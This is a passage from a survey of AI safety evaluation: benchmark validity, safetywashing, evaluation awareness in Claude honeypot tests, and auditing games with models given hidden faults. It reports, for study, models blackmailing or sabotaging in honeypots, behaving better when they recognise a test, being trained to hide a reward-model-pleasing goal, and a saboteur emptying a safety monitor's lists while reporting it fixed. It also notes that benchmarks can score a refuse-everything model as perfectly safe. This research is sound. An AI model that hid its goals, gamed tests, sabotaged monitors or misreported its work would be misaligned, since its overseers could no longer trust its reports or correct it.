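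The verification programs make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One program gave 955 of these, partly because of a last-minute bug, but even the competition's winner gave one. Users mostly have to trust these programs, unlike people who work with a proof assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

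### Whether small distances were worth studying

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected to the milestone itself. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, but found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to stay up too. A malware author can rewrite a whole program as long as it still does its job.

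The most common example in the research was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car would misread. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Signs also fall over by themselves, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. They doubted that a designer should accept more mistakes on ordinary signs in return for resistance to such markings.

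They also objected to the distance measures. If someone shifts a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one pixel, every black value can become white. A person would hardly notice, but the ℓ<sub>∞</sub> distance is the maximum possible. Other pairs of images the same distance apart can look completely different, so no threshold ε matches what people see.

Defenders of the milestone mostly accept these points. Their main reply is that small-distance robustness is necessary, though not sufficient. A classifier that fails on invisible changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, so researchers may as well start with the version they can define. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences, adds a scientific reason. Networks that outperform people on ordinary images can do worse than any person on slightly altered ones, so they must make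 decisions very differently from people. Robustness therefore measures progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture. Gilmer and colleagues were criticising papers that claimed to improve security, and didn't object to this scientific motive.

Another reply is that the tools are useful elsewhere, and VNN-COMP offers good evidence of this. Some of its problems use a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and engineers can state directly what advice is acceptable over a range of inputs. Other problems involve checking whether a network's plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's physical limits, or whether a controller keeps a drone stable. In these cases a range of inputs is a natural description of the situations the system will face, so Gilmer's main objection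 doesn't apply.

This only partly vindicates the work on images, since Katz and colleagues were already verifying the aircraft networks in 2017. The best argument for the image problem is that it gave many groups a common, difficult test for improving the same tools. It has done much less to make image classifiers secure, and Gilmer and colleagues predicted the reason. Developers have to give up a lot of ordinary accuracy to stop an attack that few real attackers need.

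### What carried over to language models

In one set of VNN-COMP problems, the goal is for a chatbot to recognise every way of asking whether it is a robot. A language model converts each question into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons uses them to decide whether the user is asking this. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains several rewordings of the question. But the proof doesn't cover the language model, which could convert another rewording into numbers outside the box.

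*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay arguing that research on attacks against language models is not making progress, explains why nobody has simply extended the image condition to a whole language model. For an image classifier, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer, so the rule has to keep the altered image close to the original. For a language model, the usual aim is that it should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the user types, so there is no original input that an attack must stay close to.

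A language model's answer is also harder to judge than a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without the relevant expertise struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Rando and colleagues describe the same change in research on removing information from models. Researchers used to seek a model identical to one that had never seen a particular training example, and they found exact solutions. With language models, they try to remove a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can say precisely where the line between the two is.

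Some researchers think the language problem is easier in one respect, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not give the right answer for every input. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in too many ways for anyone to check that a model will never reveal it. Others think the field has moved from toy problems to the real one. Researchers could have defined a limited version of the problem for text, for example by restricting how much of a sentence an attacker may change, but they mostly chose not to.

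Rando and colleagues consider that a mistake for anyone whose aim is scientific understanding. They recommend precise sub-problems like the small-distance condition, and argue that if researchers can't make progress on those, they have little hope of solving the vaguer ones. They acknowledge that the precise version remains largely unsolved after a decade. That slow progress suggests that worst-case guarantees for language models are a long way off. Developers may still be able to make successful attacks rarer, and Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. Whether making them rarer is enough depends on how much damage one successful attack could do.

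Robustness certificates have hardly carried over to language models. The warning from the broken defences has carried over better, since later tests again found that some published defences for language models were weaker than their designers reported. But these tests are less reliable than those for image models, where automated attacks could find failures better than people could and everyone could count errors in the same way. Skilled people still found attacks on language models that automated methods missed, and companies could change a model without telling the researchers testing it.

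Even the count of failures has become uncertain, because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. A defence that refuses every request would then get a perfect safety score, though it would be useless. A subtler defence might filter answers with a model much like the judge and score almost as well, while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses.

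## Checking whether a safety score measures safety

A model that refuses every request will get the same perfect score every time it takes a safety test. The score has no random error, but it is misleading because it lacks *validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the property that people say it measures. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, a refusal rate is a good measure of how often a model refuses, but weak evidence that the model will do little harm.

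*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most of their scores measure harm only indirectly. Designers turn an idea such as "harm" into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number, and each step can leave out part of the original idea. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81% tested only known kinds of failure with prepared triggers, 79% reported the share of answers that passed or failed as their main result, and 68% used single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the lines. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

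One of their examples shows that a pass rate leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, which look like similar results. But in a large collection of real conversations, 0.05% involved self-harm and 0.14% involved hateful or toxic content. Multiplying the share of requests the model doesn't refuse by how common those requests are gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 queries and one unrefused hateful request in every 15,000. Neither figure accounts for how much damage an answer would do.

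A review like this can show where a benchmark might go wrong, but researchers have to test the benchmark to find out whether it does.

### Trying a useless model and a different judge

The cheapest check is to score a program that makes no judgments at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right):

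F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If the score is instead the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones, the program gets 0.5, the same as random guessing.

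Other benchmarks use a language model to judge the answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five that all drew their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They ran 13 open models on each benchmark's prompts, then scored every answer with all five scoring methods. ForbiddenQuestions' method marked about 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while JailbreakBench's method marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first method counts almost any answer as unsafe, but the second requires specific harmful details.

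Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's result more than changing the prompts did, with a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points compared with 9.9, but this held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The effect on rankings matters more for anyone choosing between safety methods. The safest and least safe models stayed near the ends of the list, but those in the middle moved around a lot, and one model specialised for finance ranged over nine places. ImageNet's rankings changed much less when its photographs were replaced. When a team compares two similar safety methods, the difference is usually small and in the middle of the range, where the choice of judge can determine which one scores higher.

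### Whether the score follows general ability

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores ten points higher on a safety benchmark. If larger models always score higher on that benchmark, the gain may come only from the new model being larger. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term to mean presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, and develops a way to check for it.

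They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores to give every test the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so they used it as each model's ability score.

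Finally, they compared the models' order on ability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank first to fifth on ability and, in the same order, second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

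The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with ability is about as closely tied to it as another ability test would be. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended property | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising AI at tasks that are hard to check | 0.89 |
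| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
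| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks examined were closely tied to the models' general ability, and the benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which ones. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, which more capable models usually do, while MACHIAVELLI measures how a model behaves in a game.

Even for a single property, the choice of formula can decide the result. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better, but that score adds a second quantity to the calibration error. For a perfectly calibrated model that always gives the same confidence *c*, the calibration error is zero and the second quantity is *c*(1 − *c*). Such a model scores 0.25 if it is right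 half the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, so the more accurate model scores better even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across the language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

Some kinds of safety improve with ability, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. A model that understands instructions better will misread fewer of them, which is a real benefit if it prevents accidents. Ren and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a property will probably improve anyway as developers build more capable models, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't go away. On this view, the correlation is better evidence about whether a benchmark makes a good milestone than about whether it is valid. But the advice depends on the trend continuing. A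 property could improve while people can still check a model's work and stop improving once they can't, and a correlation among existing models wouldn't show this in advance.

A low correlation with capability doesn't prove much either, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would have one. A correlation also can't show why more capable models score higher. For example, the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training.

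The 2024 figures describe models that are now old. Wang and colleagues used two knowledge tests to measure the ability of models released in 2024 and 2025. Ability correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, but at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they roughly doubled the number of models to about 40, the two safety correlations changed to 0.34 and −0.16. So ability still doesn't track safety consistently, and the correlations depend a good deal on which models researchers include.

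Correlations between benchmarks are especially unreliable when they are based on only a few models. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

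A team with a new training method can test it more directly by applying it to one model and measuring both safety and ability before and after. Ren and colleagues like this kind of comparison but don't trust researchers to keep making it. They cite research on corrupted images, where early papers used scores that adjusted for ability but later papers drifted back to scores that didn't.

### Whether tests of the same property agree

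Psychologists have long checked their tests against each other. If two questionnaires both measure anxiety, people who score high on one should score high on the other (*convergent validity*). Anxiety scores should also correlate less with scores for something else, such as vocabulary (*discriminant validity*). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks and ran 53 models on them.

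Benchmarks for the same ability mostly ranked the models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety property often didn't. For refusal, bias and recognising unsafe content, many pairs of tests of the same property had correlations near or below zero. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of ability than with other tests of their own kind, although some of the correlations with ability were negative.

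BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how this can happen. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

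Disagreement between tests doesn't always mean that one of them is bad. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties, and a benchmark could measure one of them well. Agreement can also mislead, because two tests may agree as a result of using the same type of judge. Desai and colleagues found that using a language model as the judge was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than measuring the same property.

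### Whether the model behaves well because it recognises the test

All of these checks depend on a model behaving in the test as it normally would. Anthropic had reason to doubt this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests called honeypots, which give a model a chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, an AI assistant has been giving a company's secret techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance period without leaving a record.

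Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of 100 such scenarios, but in more than 80% of them its output mentioned that it might be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to this.

Anthropic tried to find out by suppressing the model's internal signal that it was being tested. The researchers gave the model pairs of short texts, such as one about an AI undergoing a test and one about an AI talking to a user. The model represents each text as long lists of numbers, and the difference between the two texts' numbers gave the researchers a direction that roughly corresponded to "this is a test". They also used directions that an automatic method had found, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. They then reran the honeypots while shifting the model's numbers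 in the opposite directions.

Every direction the researchers tried made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehavior was between 0% and 5% of scenarios for most directions, and 8–9% at most. As a control, the researchers pushed the network equally hard in ten random directions, and it never misbehaved. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any interference. In the worst case, suppressing the signal removed most of the apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 on this test.

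Two other sets of scenarios gave more favourable results. In one about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to only a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that it had also improved in other ways. The blogger thezvi reached a similar view in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model also did better in situations that could easily arise in real use, where it could not tell that it was being tested.

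The experiment can't give an exact size for the effect. Altering a network this way may make it reason less carefully, and Anthropic noticed that the altered model, unusually, deleted files without discussing the decision. The chosen directions might also carry some information about ethics as well as about tests. The estimate could also be too low, because the researchers may not have suppressed every trace of the signal. And a model could behave better in a test without planning to deceive. Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

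A simpler check is to count how often a model mentions that it is being tested, but this can miss a lot. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar test-detecting direction for each of six open models. In every model, at least one layer separated test prompts from real users' messages clearly better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had noticed a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted what the model would write. Test prompts also differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the direction may partly detect those differences rather than awareness.

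Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of honeypots for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models had, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

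### Whether the improvement appears elsewhere

There was another reason to doubt Claude Sonnet 4.5's results, besides the model's recognising tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained that model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, on invented scenarios much like the honeypots. The paper also studies what such training achieves.

They started with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different collections of written examples. Developers measure the size of such a collection in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

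| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the honeypots, though one took more resources than the other. Anthropic also ran its automated audit, which covers a much wider range of situations, and there the results differed. Training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on the parts of the audit that the training hadn't targeted. The model trained to give advice had the best overall result, although its examples were all conversations in which someone else had to make the decision.

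Other material unlike the test also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had never trained on the imitation honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides the symptom researchers were using to find the problem.

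The same score can therefore be good evidence for one model and poor evidence for another. A blackmail rate near zero is evidence about a model's character if its developer taught it to give good advice. It is much weaker evidence if the developer taught the model not to blackmail people in stories like the one in the test. Outsiders can't judge a safety score properly unless they know what the model trained on.

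The audit also has limits. Anthropic designed it, it covers a finite set of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues say it can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations it doesn't include. Goodhart's law also applies to the audit if a developer uses it to choose between training methods.

### The checks and their signs of failure

A team can run most of these checks before it adopts a benchmark as its milestone:

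- Score a program that always gives the same answer. The benchmark fails if this program beats models that can tell safe behaviour from unsafe.
- Score the same answers with a different judge. A change in which method comes out ahead is a bad sign.
- Correlate the score with general ability across a few dozen models. If the correlation is around 0.7 or higher, a better score may only mean an abler model.
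- Compare the benchmark's ranking of models with rankings from other tests. It may have the wrong name if it agrees more with tests of another property than with tests of its own.
- Suppress the model's internal signal of being tested. The score is too flattering if misbehaviour rises more than it does after an equally strong random change.
- Test the model in situations unlike its training. If only the original score has improved, the model has probably just learned the test.

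## Auditing models with faults planted in them

Checking a safety score only helps if researchers already know which kind of misbehaviour to measure, and a model may have a fault that nobody has thought to test for. If investigators study the model for a month and find nothing, they can't tell whether it is sound or they missed something.

One way around this is to give a model a known fault, hide the details from a second group of researchers, and see whether that group can find it. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study, and call the exercise an *auditing game*. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI used an early version to test its methods for understanding image classifiers. One researcher altered a network, for example to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the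 change from the network's internals, without looking at the pictures it got wrong.

*Automating Auditing*, a proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, moved the game to language models and suggested eventually training a language model to do the auditing. Hubinger liked the game because an auditor has to find the specific fault someone else has hidden, while a researcher who explores a network freely can publish whatever turns out to be understandable. He also wanted a judge, because the attacker who plants a fault can be wrong about what it is. In one imagined game, the attacker removes every mention of transformers, the network design behind language models, from the training data. The auditor finds that the model doesn't know the word "transformer" but can still describe a well-known example of one. The attacker planted a smaller fault than intended, so the auditor gets a high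 score even though its answer differs from the attacker's.

### Four teams and one hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which Sam Marks helped to lead, describes the first large game with a language model. The planted fault was based on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. They usually score a chatbot's answers with a *reward model*, a second network trained to imitate human judgement, and adjust the chatbot to score higher. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to give answers that the reward model overrates instead of good ones.

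Anthropic invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that described them as real. According to one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52, and found that it exploited the other five too. The only link between these behaviours was the information that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. At first the model readily admitted this. Further training taught it never to do so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

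Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three could search a sample of its training data, and one could not. After a period of open-ended investigation, Anthropic showed each team one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain the behaviour's cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with access to the training data succeeded and the fourth failed. Some clues came from talking to the model, which rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening of what looked like a private note, the model sometimes continued it by mentioning that it should avoid talking about reward models. The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the 52 mistakes. A team that had found them could read the list or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

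One researcher on the fastest team took 90 minutes to find the documents that explained the planted fault, using a tool that picks out concepts in a network's internal activity. Anthropic later discovered that an ordinary search of the data for text about worrying AI behaviour would have worked just as well. A real fault may have no such documents. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

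In the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks estimates that building the model for the game took eight to twelve months of one person's full-time work, about 30% of it spent on the technique of training with invented documents. He thinks he could now build another of similar quality in one and a half to three months. But each team could play only once, because auditors who know the answer can't usefully play again.

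### Replacing the human auditors

An AI agent can play the same game any number of times, starting fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One played the game that the four teams had played and found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these figures may be too high.

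Of the other two agents, one wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person then had to read many suspicious conversations.

Human reading can be essential to these audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of these models emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that it was fixed. A researcher working with an auditing agent had two hours to tell the three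 saboteurs from two harmless models, and identified all five correctly.

The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two made no effort to hide, and the agent correctly flagged individual conversations in which they gave themselves away, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made their average scores harder to distinguish from the saboteurs'.

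### AuditBench

When an auditing game can be repeated, a researcher can measure how much a tool helps by comparing an agent's success with and without it. But one model organism is too narrow a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56, all built from the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only praise to people who say they work at Anthropic.

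Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder method used examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised answers that disclosed the behaviour. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for each of 14 behaviours gave 56 models. The researchers report that the stronger method cut the disclosure rate from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

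The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat normally with the model it was auditing, usually had one extra tool, and could make ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of the 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success |
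|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without a helper | The agent has to think of its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
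| Petri summaries | Another auditing agent reports on its own conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts for the tool and returns all the results. It made a large difference because agents were bad at using the tools themselves. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools did harm by distracting the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the *tool-to-agent gap*, because a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. For example, the Petri summaries directly described one model becoming more and more excitable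 as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for flattery.

How the researchers planted the fault mattered as much as the tool. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and silenced by the milder method, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and silenced by the stronger one. On that hardest group, no tool raised the agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because a model trained on documents about its own fault produces more of them when given raw text to continue. If so, the best tool on the benchmark succeeds partly because of how the researchers planted the faults.

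On ImageNet, the ranking of network designs stayed mostly the same when the dataset changed, even though the scores changed. AuditBench's rankings are less stable, since tools that help on one group of models can hurt on another. Its scoring is also generous, because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A developer given ten guesses about a new model would still have to find out which, if any, were right.

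### Marks and Ngo on whether auditing should have a score

In an essay written after the July 2025 agents and before AuditBench, Marks proposed that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise auditing agents' success on a standard set of test models. For example, researchers who study *model diffing*, which means finding out how two models differ, tend to judge a new method by whether its results look plausible. Marks would have them give the method to an agent and see whether the agent more often discovers, say, that training on insecure code has made a model misbehave in other ways too.

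He said agents' success was the right kind of measure of progress but was not ready yet. The field needed many more test models, which would have to change as AI did. It also needed rules for researchers who know the answers, since someone who knows that one model was built to commit sabotage may write instructions that nudge the agent towards looking for sabotage. AuditBench, which Marks co-wrote, meets part of this need. Its developers tuned their tools on only 12 of the 56 models, and they released everything so that other groups could compare tools on the same task, much as speech researchers did under the common task method.

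Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that "Numbers-Go-Up Science" is an oxymoron. He drew on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between routine research within an accepted set of ideas and revolutions that replace those ideas. Ngo argued that scientists describe the world in new terms after a revolution, so no score chosen beforehand can compare the new theory with the old one. Physicists after Galileo would have had no idea which number to improve in order to reach later discoveries. Predicting which open questions in biology the theory of evolution would answer was about as hard as inventing the theory.

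Ngo also thinks alignment is a problem in the first place because machine learning researchers pursue scores without trying to explain how their systems think. The subject is confusing, so he would rather junior researchers stay unsure what to work on and learn to judge research for themselves than rely on a bad metric, which would make them more confident and less accurate.

Marks answered with his example of the atomic physicists, who proved their insight by doing something nobody else could. He accepted that a change of ideas could alter which problems matter, but pointed out that this is an argument against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a score. Someone who thinks concrete problems can be useful would still have to show what is wrong with auditing games in particular. He said he was defending only this metric, not metrics in general. Another commenter supported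 him by arguing that alignment is mainly an engineering goal and that engineering can get well ahead of scientific understanding.

A benchmark score can reflect a real change of ideas, but it can also rise without one. AlexNet was a real change, and it clearly improved results on ImageNet, a test researchers had chosen before anyone expected that change. Chess programs' ratings, however, rose for decades through a method that taught researchers little about thinking. Auditors in an auditing game can use any method, so a better theory of how networks form goals should raise their success rate, unless it also changes what people count as a fault. But the largest gain on AuditBench so far came from having a helper write more prompts, which is useful but closer to the progress in chess.

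Some replies to Marks questioned whether small gains in the score mean much. One commenter expected most methods to succeed on a given model organism either nearly always or almost never, so a rise from 50% to 60% would matter less than making an impossible case easy. Some of AuditBench's results fit this pattern. In one model sceptical about AI regulation, the agent with ordinary chat found the fault in one run out of 16, and two of the tools with helpers each raised this to 15. The same commenter thought building good model organisms was the hardest and most valuable work, and Marks agreed.

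### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A planted fault usually comes from a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave traces that a tool picks up easily. A fault that emerged during normal training might be spread more thinly through the network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then used four tools that read or alter a model's internal activity.

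Auditing success varied widely between models that behaved almost identically. No planting method consistently produced the easiest quirks to detect, but quirks blended into the model's original training were usually among the hardest. Quirks were also harder to find when a fresh model learned them only by imitating another model's answers. One tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the imitating models. Real faults probably arise more like the blended quirks, which suggests that tests on standard model organisms make auditing tools look better than they are. However, the models had only about a billion weights, and none of the quirks was dangerous.

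The training that plants a fault can also make the fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car by following a hidden rule. The training had rewarded one-word answers, "yes" or "no", and some of the models could no longer explain their decisions. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. With one of the nine tools they tried, success at finding the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

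The direction isn't consistent even within one set of models. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in models that answered medical questions and had an agent audit 163 of them. Models that had kept more of their medical accuracy gave away more about a planted racial bias. With a gender bias, models that had kept more of their conversational ability gave away less. The researchers recommend repairing some of the damage by averaging the faulty model's weights with the original's:

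new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × faulty weights

In one model, a *q* of 0.8 left the planted bias about as frequent as before and brought the model's other abilities closer to those of the original model. The researchers warn that Goodhart's law could apply to their measures of realism.

Even a careful copy of a planted fault can behave differently from the original. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's original documents to plant the goal of pleasing reward models in Llama 3.3 70B. Giving Anthropic's model the start of a sentence about why "the assistant" behaves strangely, and letting it finish, had revealed something about reward models in 11.4% of attempts, but this almost never worked on the copy.

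All of this makes it hard to say whether a tool's success on planted faults overestimates or underestimates its success on real ones. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, by Taylor and Bloom, describes a game that the auditors lost and gives reasons for error in both directions. A commenter on Marks's essay was more worried about future systems. Persistent questioning often exposes present models because they are poor at concealing their aims, but the commenter didn't expect it to work on the systems that would be most dangerous.

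### Faults that nobody planted

Marks acknowledged this weakness, writing that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress in auditing came from model organisms, because researchers might develop methods that work only on them. He suggested testing agents on released models whose faults people have since discovered. For example, an agent could try to find the reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 or the flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

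Such a test could show that an agent missed a known fault, but not that it found every fault, because nobody has a complete list of a released model's faults. The agent may also have read about the faults. News of GPT-4o's flattery spread widely online, so a language model trained since then could guess the answer without investigating. To avoid this, researchers would have to use an older agent or a fault that was not yet public.

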